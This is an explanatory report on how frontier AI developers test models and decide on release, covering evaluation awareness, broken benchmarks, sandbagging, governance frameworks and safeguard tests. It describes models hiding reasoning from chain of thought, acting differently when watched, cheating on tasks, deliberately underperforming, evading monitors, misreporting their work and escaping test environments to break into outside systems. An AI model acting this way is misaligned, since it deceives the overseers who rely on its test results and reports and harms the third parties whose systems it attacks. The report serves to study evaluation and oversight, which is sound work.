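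A lower rate of stated test awareness could mean that a model recognises fewer tests or that it writes about them less. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always mention in its reasoning that it was aware of being tested. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had more control than Sol over what it wrote in its chain of thought, and was less likely to include incriminating information there. Counts based on what models write are therefore best treated as minimum estimates of how often they recognise tests. Figures from different developers are also hard to compare because their scenarios differ, and models recognise a test more often when it has obvious clues than when it is realistic.

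#### What awareness does to behaviour

A common concern is that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Researchers at Anthropic examined this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing parts of its internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested and misbehaved more, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. This suggests that some of the model's good behaviour in tests depended on recognising them. The experiment is less convincing evidence of how much did, because suppressing internal activity may also disturb a model in other ways.

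Models' awareness that they are being tested also makes it harder to tell whether training has worked. In the 2025 study with Apollo Research, OpenAI trained its o3 model to reason about a set of rules against scheming, and the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI acknowledged that part of this drop may have occurred because the model became better at recognising tests.

The more recent *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the test. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test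 cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

This seems to be because the models often misunderstood the purpose of the test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. In the second case, they presumably took the genuine warning for a trick.

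Hsu and Arnesen then tested this explanation by changing what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Stating the correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, and stating the wrong one lowered it. This is stronger evidence than the original comparison, which matched test cases to real ones only approximately.

The test can make a model's behaviour look better or worse than it is in real use, and the size of the error varies between models. A developer therefore cannot correct for a model's awareness of being tested by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse. The test was still useful for comparing models, since those that did better in it also tended to do better in real use. This supports using such tests to notice a regression like GPT-6.1 Astra's, but not to estimate how often a model will fail after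 release.

### Making the evidence harder to distort

One response is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic has built scenarios from real internal transcripts and connected them to realistic computer systems, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. OpenAI uses replays for the same purpose, and models thought they were being tested about as rarely in replays as in real use, according to the paper on them. But newer models are better at noticing details that do not fit, such as a simulated tool that gives inconsistent answers. Developers therefore have to keep checking their scenarios, because one that seemed real to earlier models may be obviously artificial to newer ones.

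Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test, which could reveal awareness that the chain of thought leaves out. Experiments that suppress this awareness can then show whether it affected the result. But Anthropic says its ways of measuring awareness are imperfect, and models may recognise tests more consistently than it can detect. It also warns that models could deliberately underperform on capability tests, which would distort those results as well.

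Data from real use avoids the problem of artificial scenarios, but much of it arrives after the developer has decided whether to release the model. Internal use can provide some of it earlier. OpenAI has begun tracking the gap between models' behaviour in tests and in real use, which should at least show which tests to give less weight next time. The Indian Express reports that the company has also proposed that developers track how often models recognise tests during training and set thresholds that would block further progress.

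Outside evaluators may be able to combine these kinds of evidence. Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (November 2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert the controls on them, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to judge how much its staff could see.

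## How capability scores go wrong

A capability score can be wrong even if the model does not detect that it is being tested. A score that is too low may lead the developer to release a dangerous model without the protections it needs, while a score that is too high may lead it to delay or restrict a harmless model. In tests of safeguards and behaviour, a high score favours release, so errors have the opposite effects.

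### Faulty and leaked questions

The best evidence of how often tests contain mistakes comes from general benchmarks, since so many people use them. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects, all checked by human reviewers. Automated tests grade each model's solutions. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected working solutions.

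OpenAI chose 138 problems that a model had failed, so the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower than 59.4%. Still, 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, about 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed those and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best score had already reached 80.9%, according to Useful Machines, a site that summarised the findings. A model could therefore become much better at programming and gain only a few points, and a score well above 84% might mean that it remembered the answers.

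OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after an audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A separate audit, posted on the forum LessWrong as *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% were unsolvable. Some tests accepted a solution only if it used the original programmer's names for parts of the program. Mathematics benchmarks have similar flaws. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the research organisation Epoch AI (2026) addressed errors in 42% of its set of very difficult mathematics problems.

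A capability test that rejects correct answers makes a model look less capable, which favours release. Leaked questions usually make it look more capable, which leads to unnecessary caution. SWE-bench's problems come from public projects, so a model may have seen the solutions in training or may find them during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. On a test of safe behaviour, a leak favours release, because the model can recognise the question and give the approved answer. A benchmark with both faulty and leaked questions may produce a believable total score that hides both problems.

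Mistakes in general benchmarks rarely decide a release by themselves, although OpenAI tracks coding progress under its Preparedness Framework and warns that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases. Dangerous-capability tests may contain just as many mistakes, and fewer people can find them. Anyone can read SWE-bench's problems and report errors, but tests on biological weapons are usually private, and only a few specialists can judge whether the official answers are right. Having specialists write a test doesn't guarantee correct answers either, since they also wrote FrontierMath, which contained errors.

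Suppose a weapons test has 60 questions and a threshold of 80%. If the grading rejects correct answers to 18 of them, the same 30% rate as on SWE-bench Pro, a model that answered every question correctly would score 70% and fall below the threshold. A threshold based on experts' scores partly corrects for this if the experts took the same test, because the faulty questions lower their scores too. A threshold based on expert opinion, such as the 0.60 on OpenAI's protein test, doesn't correct for them.

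Testers can have independent specialists check the questions, starting with those that strong models fail. This finds correct answers that the grading rejects, but testers also need to read a sample of successful attempts to find wrong answers that it accepts. To deal with leaks, testers can write new questions and keep them private, as OpenAI did when it built a cyber benchmark from recently disclosed security flaws. These two remedies conflict somewhat, because each additional reviewer makes a leak more likely.

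### The software around the model

A model's score also depends on its scaffolding, or harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles in which the model has to work out the rules. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports two scores for Astra from the same day, 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing long tasks.

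The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models, because the standard harness does not favour any developer's model. The higher score is more relevant to a release decision, since an attacker would use whatever software worked best. If ARC-AGI-3 were a dangerous-capability test with a threshold of 80%, the choice of harness alone would determine whether Astra crossed it.

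A poor harness nearly always makes a model look less capable. In a biological and chemical weapons exercise, teams of experts used Claude Mythos 5.2 to develop plans. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that the teams had significant operational problems, which came from particular products and tools and did not necessarily reflect the model's ability. The teams might have produced better plans with better software.

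Security precautions can also make capability scores too low. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access, after models got out of their test environments. This is sensible, but an attacker's model would have internet access, so tests without it may underestimate the danger.

Testers can try several harnesses and use the highest score, although users may still build a better one after release.

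### Tests that have become too easy

METR's best-known capability measure, the 50% time horizon, resembles AISI's measure of cyber ability but uses a 50% success rate instead of 80%. METR fits a curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths, then finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR's method of estimating the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time works well if the model fails many of the longer tasks. But only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a human 16 hours or more. If a model solves most of those, the estimate falls at a length for which METR has almost no data, and one more success or failure can change it a lot. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

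GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated on tasks, and METR's estimate for the model depends heavily on how the cheating is scored. METR's June 2026 post gives three estimates: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours of human work. Counting the cheating as success rather than failure raises the estimate. METR did not consider the figures robust.

When a model cheats on a task, the result is weak evidence of whether it could have done the task honestly. The most cautious approach is to use the highest score, which counts cheating as success, but this could make a model look extremely capable just because it is good at finding answer keys. It is better to close the loophole and repeat the test. Testers should also report the cheating separately, because it is useful evidence about the model's propensities.

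When a model gets nearly every question on a test right, the test is saturated and can no longer rule out any danger. The model may have barely managed the hardest questions or be capable of far more, and its score would be about the same either way.

A saturated test should make a developer more cautious, but the developer may instead discount the high score. The online post *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* criticised OpenAI's assessment of o3 for this reason. OpenAI had observed that one biology test was close to saturation, and o3 matched or beat experts on the other three. Yet the company concluded, without explaining why, that its models did not meaningfully help novices make biological threats.

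The usual response is to build harder tests, but these are expensive because testers also have to time people doing each task. If METR added 50 tasks of 40 hours each and had three people attempt each one, the attempts would take 6,000 hours, or more than three years of full-time work for one person.

Another response to saturation is to use a measure without a maximum. In the exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. These estimates show progress that a saturated test would not, but they depend on the graders' opinions.

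### Weak proxies

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure, and external validity if its results carry over to real conditions. A test can lack either one even if it is built and run without errors.

A multiple-choice test meant to measure knowledge may measure recognition instead. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, points out that it is much easier to pick the capital of Laos from a list with London, Paris and Rome than to name it unaided. Batalis, a biochemist, also warns that when a model finds errors deliberately added to a published laboratory procedure, this is not direct evidence that it can help a user whose experiment has failed. OpenAI's test of correcting errors in procedures, the only High-level biology test on which Astra scored below the mark, has this weakness.

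A proxy test can lead evaluators to block a harmless model or release a dangerous one. If the test is easier than the real task, a harmless model may look dangerous. If the test requires something an attacker would not need, such as recalling facts that anyone can look up, a dangerous model may look harmless.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that existing tests do not provide strong evidence that models enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, largely because the tests are limited in what they can show. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic had been largely justified in applying its ASL-3 safeguards, because the results made the danger plausible. It also thought that answering the strongest sceptics would probably require trials of physical work, like the one Hong and colleagues later published.

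Test designers can avoid some of these problems by defining the ability in advance, measuring only that ability and using a representative set of tasks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of construct validity in language-model benchmarks, recommends these steps. It also recommends analysing the model's errors, which can show whether the model lacked the ability or failed for an unrelated reason, such as the format of the answers.

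#### Refusal rates and single prompts

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) examines similar problems in tests of safe behaviour. The paper distinguishes these tests, which measure whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be, from capability tests. Anthropic acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

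Refusal rates are easy to measure but can reward the wrong behaviour. A model that refused every question about suicide would get a perfect score on a test that counted refusals, but it would fail to direct anyone in crisis towards help. Anthropic says that in biology and cybersecurity "an appropriate response is rarely a flat refusal", because many questions have legitimate uses. It recommends measuring how often a model helps with harmful requests and, separately, how often it refuses harmless ones.

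Single-prompt tests miss users who gradually lead a model towards a harmful answer. In an example from the paper described by Business Standard, a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question looks harmless, but together they suggest that the user wants to target vulnerable people.

Anthropic recommends having another AI model play the user and respond to the tested model. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point in the conversation. This standard is much stricter than grading each response separately. If a model had a 2% chance of giving a bad response to each message, it would fail about 10% of five-message conversations. A developer that switches to this test should therefore expect a higher failure rate and cannot compare it directly with the old one.

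Both problems make a model look safer than it is, which biases the decision towards release. Simulated conversations reduce these problems, but the simulated user is another proxy and may behave differently from a real one. Anthropic advises testers to state how simulated and real users may differ and to check the results against real use where possible.

The grader can also be wrong. AI graders can miss harmful information or prefer longer answers, and one might mark a response as safe because it contains a warning, even if dangerous instructions follow. Ryan reports that Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts. Developers could also publish how often the two disagreed and in which direction. The direction matters because a grader that sometimes calls dangerous answers harmless can let a dangerous model through, while the opposite error wastes the developer's time.

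### Sandbagging

A model may also score low on purpose. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues told GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects. Both models did, and they still did well on harmless questions.

Apollo Research's *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024) tested whether models would underperform without being told to. The models found a document indicating that a high score on an arithmetic test would lead to the removal of their arithmetic ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 34%, compared with 99% when it had a reason to do well. These experiments show that models can deliberately underperform, but not that any model has done so on a real release test.

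Anthropic's 2026 risk report, as described by Business Standard, considers two ways a model could come to hide a dangerous ability during testing. Humans could instruct it to, or it could decide to do so itself, perhaps to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. In either case, the misleadingly low score would favour release, and the developer would find no faulty question or broken tool to explain it.

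#### Recovering the hidden ability

Fine-tuning is the most promising way to recover a hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the full ability without the password, and it sometimes recovered other hidden abilities.

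In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team try to identify the underperforming ones. The second team could not do so reliably. However, training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement after training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This ambiguity matters less for a release decision, because the developer should use the higher score in either case.

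Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can be unreliable without good demonstrations to train on, for example when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people who would provide them. Fine-tuning should therefore work better for testing whether a model can help with known weapons than whether it can design new ones, since experts may not know the correct answers for new designs. The models in these experiments also had artificial restrictions, which may be easier to remove than a strategy that a model developed during training.

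Developers also search models' written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model grade 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The transcripts came from several models, including the final version and two partly trained ones. Anthropic thought it unlikely that a model would sandbag without ever mentioning it. thezvi objects that this assumption may fail in the most dangerous cases, because a model good at deception would also be good at leaving no trace.

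Opus 4.6 also shows that low scores can be hard to interpret. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can secretly carry out a harmful side task, it did worse than its predecessor in two conditions. Anthropic was confident the low scores were real but did not explain why. thezvi considered sandbagging very unlikely because the model had done well in other settings. In another test, of whether the model could choose the best moments for harmful actions, Anthropic believed it had not drawn out the model's full ability and had no better test.

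In an outside review, METR (2026) thought that Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment of it, and recommended examining more closely whether the model could disguise its reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that neither capability tests nor auditing games strongly support the reliability claims that such assessments depend on.

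Frameworks offer little guidance on what to do if testers suspect sandbagging. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists it as a subject for further research and sets no threshold for it. But the company's usual practice suggests that if testers have good reason to think a model held back, the developer should treat it as having crossed the threshold for the capability being tested until better evidence is available, because a low score cannot then rule out the danger.

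### The version tested and the version released

Developers often keep training a model while testers are working on it, so the tested version may be weaker than the released one. When it is, the test results make release look safer than it is. ARC never had the final version of GPT-4, and a later version of Mythos Preview did better than an earlier one on AISI's cyber ranges.

The tested model can also be stronger than the released one. According to thezvi, METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. METR also estimated that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times, but this figure concerned a different internal model. Neither result therefore applies directly to the released Mythos 5.2.

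Safeguards can also distort capability scores. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with the same underlying hacking ability as Claude Mythos but much stricter filters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that soon after the launch, even the question "What is protein?" caused the system to switch to a less capable model. Outsiders who run a biology benchmark on such a system may be measuring a mix of two models.

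Anthropic had also planned to make Fable 5 give worse answers about developing frontier models, without telling users. After researchers objected, it agreed to switch these requests openly to Claude Opus 4.8. Under the original plan, outside testers could have mistaken a deliberate restriction for a lack of ability.

A low score for a model tested with its filters on is evidence that the safeguards work, and should not count as evidence that the model itself lacks the capability.

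Developers can reduce the other mismatches by repeating their automated tests on the final version and stating which version each tester used. Laboratory trials take longer to repeat, so their results will nearly always be for an older model than the one awaiting release.

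## Who decides, and what they can decide

After testers score a model and check the scores for errors, someone at the company has to decide how to act on the results. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes who reviews the evidence at each stage and who makes the final decision.

### From a test result to a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across the company, first reads the Capabilities Report on the automated tests. If it finds that a model has reached the High threshold, the SAG also needs a Safeguards Report. This report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm in the planned release and the protections against each. It also covers how well the protections work, how much risk remains, and any weaknesses in the evidence. OpenAI expects most releases to reuse safeguards from earlier ones, so a new model may need little extra safeguard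 testing.

The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. Its recommendation goes to OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the CEO or someone the CEO designates.

| Who | What they decide | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Whether the model has reached a threshold and whether its safeguards are adequate | The CEO or the CEO's designate |
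| CEO or designate | Whether to release the model and how much remaining risk to accept | The board |
| Board, advised by its Safety and Security Committee | Whether to reverse the decision or require a different one | Nobody named in the framework |

The SAG cannot block a release. The framework states that leadership can make decisions without the group's participation, so the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. Leadership could therefore decline to reappoint a member who often opposed launches.

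The board has real power over the CEO, but the framework does not require it to approve each release. The board's committee can see how the process works, review decisions and demand reports. This oversight works only if the committee learns about a disputed decision early enough to intervene.

Judgement can depart from the scores at four points:

- In unclear cases, the SAG decides whether the framework applies to a model at all. Minor updates are covered only if they have a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address.
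- The SAG can weigh a score against other evidence, such as doubts about the test or the expert assessments that OpenAI considered for Astra.
- The SAG decides whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough.
- Leadership can accept the remaining risk or reject the SAG's advice.

OpenAI has since added more reviews. In November 2026, it said that a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before external release. It said these decisions "may be reviewed" with the SAG, whereas the 2025 framework has the group review every covered release. The new wording allows a release decision to be made without the SAG, though perhaps the group now sees a smaller share of decisions only because there are more of them.

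Under its governance framework for legal requirements, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could invalidate that justification. If one of those conditions occurs after launch, reviewers have a clear reason to reopen the decision.

### Procedures at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Amazon

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares the written procedures of twelve developers. It assesses version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, which version 3 replaced in February 2026.

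Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, staff sent reports on capabilities and safeguards to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer's duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions and making sure the policy had enough resources. The two shared their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. An executive who approves decisions can act more decisively than an advisory committee like OpenAI's, but the policy gave Anthropic no standing group to challenge the officer's judgement.

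Google DeepMind's framework is vague about what happens after the company's internal body approves a model's safety case. For example, the company may update its safety cases and safeguards after release "if deemed necessary", but it doesn't commit to doing so. Stelling and colleagues scored the framework at 10% or less for its escalation procedures, which are its plans for passing urgent problems to the right people.

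Amazon's framework requires the team that runs the tests to report any result above a critical threshold to the senior vice-president in charge of model development, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. The security officer provides a second view, since the vice-president has an interest in launching the model. The rule does not require the team to report a model that falls just short of the threshold.

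### Scoring the frameworks

Most of the researchers who made the comparison worked at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them.

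Each criterion has a checklist. A framework scores 0% if it does not mention the subject, 50% if it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Firm promises score higher than statements about what a company "may" do. One or two researchers gave the initial scores and two others reviewed them.

| | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
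| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 75% |

OpenAI received 90% for having an advisory committee, because its framework gives the SAG a clear duty to review the evidence and make recommendations. It received only 50% for having people who can challenge management, partly because leadership can decide without the SAG. It received nothing for internal audit. A reader who looked only at the 90% would overestimate how much the SAG can restrain the CEO.

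The last row of the table shows that a company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would score 75%, compared with 49% for the leading company. It could, for example, combine Anthropic's responsible officer, OpenAI's advisory group and G42's risk committee. Because AI companies already use these arrangements, a developer can hardly claim that they are impractical.

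The study assessed only what companies promise in their frameworks, so the scores are a poor guide to how safely each company behaves. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card even though it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Conversely, a company with good private procedures but a vague framework would score too low.

The rankings also depend on the method. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, whereas another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. G42's framework came third, and the researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped write it. A company advised by the people who wrote the criteria is likely to do well on them, even without favouritism.

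### What safeguard evaluations add

Safeguard evaluations tell the decision-makers whether a model has the protection that its capability scores call for.

A simple approach is to add the safeguards and rerun the capability tests. Amazon and Microsoft promise to do this. OpenAI abandoned the method in 2025 and called it flawed. A model that refuses every question in a weapons test will score zero, but an attacker who spends a week rewording the questions may still get answers.

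OpenAI's framework instead starts with a claim about why a malicious user could not cause severe harm, then suggests ways to test it.

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Users cannot get dangerous help from the model | How often expert attackers succeed with given resources; results of public rewards for finding jailbreaks |
| Monitoring stops misuse before it does too much harm | The share of harmful requests that monitors catch; the share of alerts that are correct; how quickly staff fix a new jailbreak |
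| People with access will not misuse it | Results from releasing the model to gradually larger groups while watching for abuse |

OpenAI first tested GPT-6 Astra's refusals without the classifiers that protect the public version. It used attacker models to write prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity that would get past the refusals of earlier GPT models. Astra refused far more often than those earlier models, but the comparison is biased in Astra's favour because the testers had chosen prompts designed to defeat its predecessors. To check whether Astra had merely learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to produce training data.

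In a second test, the attackers could read Astra's answers and change their approach over several messages. Astra passed only if it withstood every attack within a fixed number of attempts. This standard measures protection against a persistent user better than an average refusal rate does.

Suppose a jailbreak attempt succeeds 0.5% of the time and each attempt is independent. Someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. If monitors ban the user after five attempts, the chance falls to about 2.5%. But if the user can open 20 accounts, they can make 100 attempts again. OpenAI's framework therefore also suggests testing whether attackers can create many accounts without detection.

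Testers also measure how much safeguards hinder honest users. OpenAI reported that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to refuse harmless ones. But Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted Astra's cyber restrictions would also block some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix security flaws.

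The risk that a model will act dangerously on its own requires different tests. Testers can train an agent to be as hostile as possible and check whether monitors catch it. They can also check whether a model can escape a deliberately weakened version of the company's security controls. If it cannot, it is less likely to escape the real ones.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI still released the model, describing its alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one. The decision was defensible if the alignment results were reliable, but monitoring is weakest when those results are wrong, because a misaligned model may try to evade it.

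#### How much risk is acceptable

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. To decide whether they do, its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) considers how capable the model is, how the harm could happen, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk other companies' models already create. Staff also set a threshold for how effective each safeguard must be. The framework gives no figures for these thresholds and no maximum probability of severe harm.

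Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. None scored above 25% for showing that their safeguards against misuse met the required standard. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was somewhat stricter about the period after release. For a model under ASL-3, it required the company to state in advance what evidence would show that the risk remained within the accepted range.

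A numerical threshold would be hard to justify, since nobody has good data on how often a given safeguard failure would lead to mass deaths. But a developer could set a more practical standard, such as requiring that a team of five experts fail to get a complete set of dangerous instructions after a month of trying.

### The possible outcomes

Reviewers have more options than approving or rejecting a model.

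| Outcome | Example | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary release | Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Anthropic judged that the less strict ASL-2 safeguards were enough |
| Release with added safeguards | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | The model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity |
| Restricted access | GPT-6 Cyber, November 2026 | OpenAI built the model to find and exploit security flaws for authorised work |
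| Delay | OpenAI's latest models, summer 2026 | The company needed to strengthen its research environments and monitoring |
| Cancellation | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The model did not reliably stay within its authorisation or report its work accurately |

Added safeguards let OpenAI sell Astra to the general public even though the model was at the company's highest danger level. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users its systems had flagged as high-risk, and limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities. Axios reports that OpenAI also claimed the safeguards on its products would have prevented a July incident in which its models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI based this claim on tests run after the incident, and it is easier to show that safeguards would stop a known attack than a new one.

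Two months later, OpenAI restricted access to a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company gave the model to a small group of vetted customers and planned to expand access over the following weeks. OpenAI said that the model had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. GPT-6 Cyber and Astra both had a Critical rating, but who could use them depended on how much of the ability remained available after OpenAI applied its safeguards, not on the rating alone.

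OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, citing the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. A delay during training is less disruptive in one respect, because customers are not yet expecting the model.

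Outsiders can also find it hard to tell a delay from a cancellation. Two months after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI cited the model as an example of holding models back "when we need more time to meet our safety standards". Outsiders may learn which it was only if OpenAI eventually releases the model.

A developer can also withdraw a model after launch, although the Preparedness Framework has no specific rule for this. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it promises to check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are still sufficient. The board's power to reverse decisions could presumably extend to ending a release.

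### Should the developer be the judge?

The developer knows the model best. Its staff can see unpublished results, repeat a doubtful test and examine how the safeguards work. They can also fix the problems they find, whereas an outside judge might only be able to approve or reject the model. OpenAI's framework has a fast track for urgent risks, which the company can use without waiting for a regulator to understand the evidence.

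Discretion also lets the developer take a test's faults into account, and developers have sometimes made expensive decisions in favour of safety. OpenAI said its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". This is some evidence that the company takes its process seriously, but outsiders who see which models it held back still cannot tell how many others it should have.

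The argument against is that the person who decides has a large interest in the answer. At OpenAI, the CEO is responsible for the company's commercial success and also decides how much risk to accept on behalf of people who never agreed to it. The company gets the revenue from a successful launch, but most of the victims of a disaster would be outside the company. This matters even if the CEO is honest, because someone who wants to launch can sincerely conclude that the safeguards are good enough when the evidence is ambiguous and the standard is as vague as "sufficiently".

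The same leaders control the people who provide the evidence. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack. According to the report, the company divided the team's work among existing teams to streamline itself before going public. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. The framework gives the SAG no power to prevent such a reorganisation.

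Other high-risk industries use independent checks to stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. Stelling and colleagues found few such checks in the twelve AI company frameworks they assessed, seven of which scored 0% for internal audit. An internal auditor would still work for the company, but could report to the board without going through the people who want to launch the model.

The developer's expertise is a strong reason for it to produce and explain the evidence, but a weaker reason to give the CEO the last word. The board could take a larger part without having that expertise. For example, OpenAI could require the board's approval whenever the CEO wants to release a model against the SAG's advice. Most releases would be unaffected, and the board would have to examine the few that the company's own experts advised against.

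OpenAI could also publish those disagreements. In its framework, it promises to explain the reasoning behind major releases, and employees can ask for a summary of the SAG's recommendation, with limits on sensitive information. OpenAI does not promise to share a summary of the recommendation with the public. It can therefore give its reasons for a launch in a system card without revealing that its safety advisers opposed the launch.

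## Gates on training and internal use

A release gate cannot prevent harm that occurs before release. During reinforcement learning, models run code and use tools. Testers ask them to attack computer systems, and staff give them access to company files. A thief could copy the weights before the public knows that the model exists. These risks became much more concrete in 2026, when models from several developers escaped their test environments. OpenAI and Anthropic later held back training and internal use as well as releases.

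### What went wrong in 2026

In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on frontier training runs and models its staff were using, because it considered those the riskiest. It had to choose precautions for the test before it knew how dangerous the model was, since capability tests are meant to find that out.

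On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude had broken into three organisations during evaluations. The company found the breaches by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This suggests that nobody noticed them when they happened. Google and Meta later disclosed breaches that occurred during their own cybersecurity tests.

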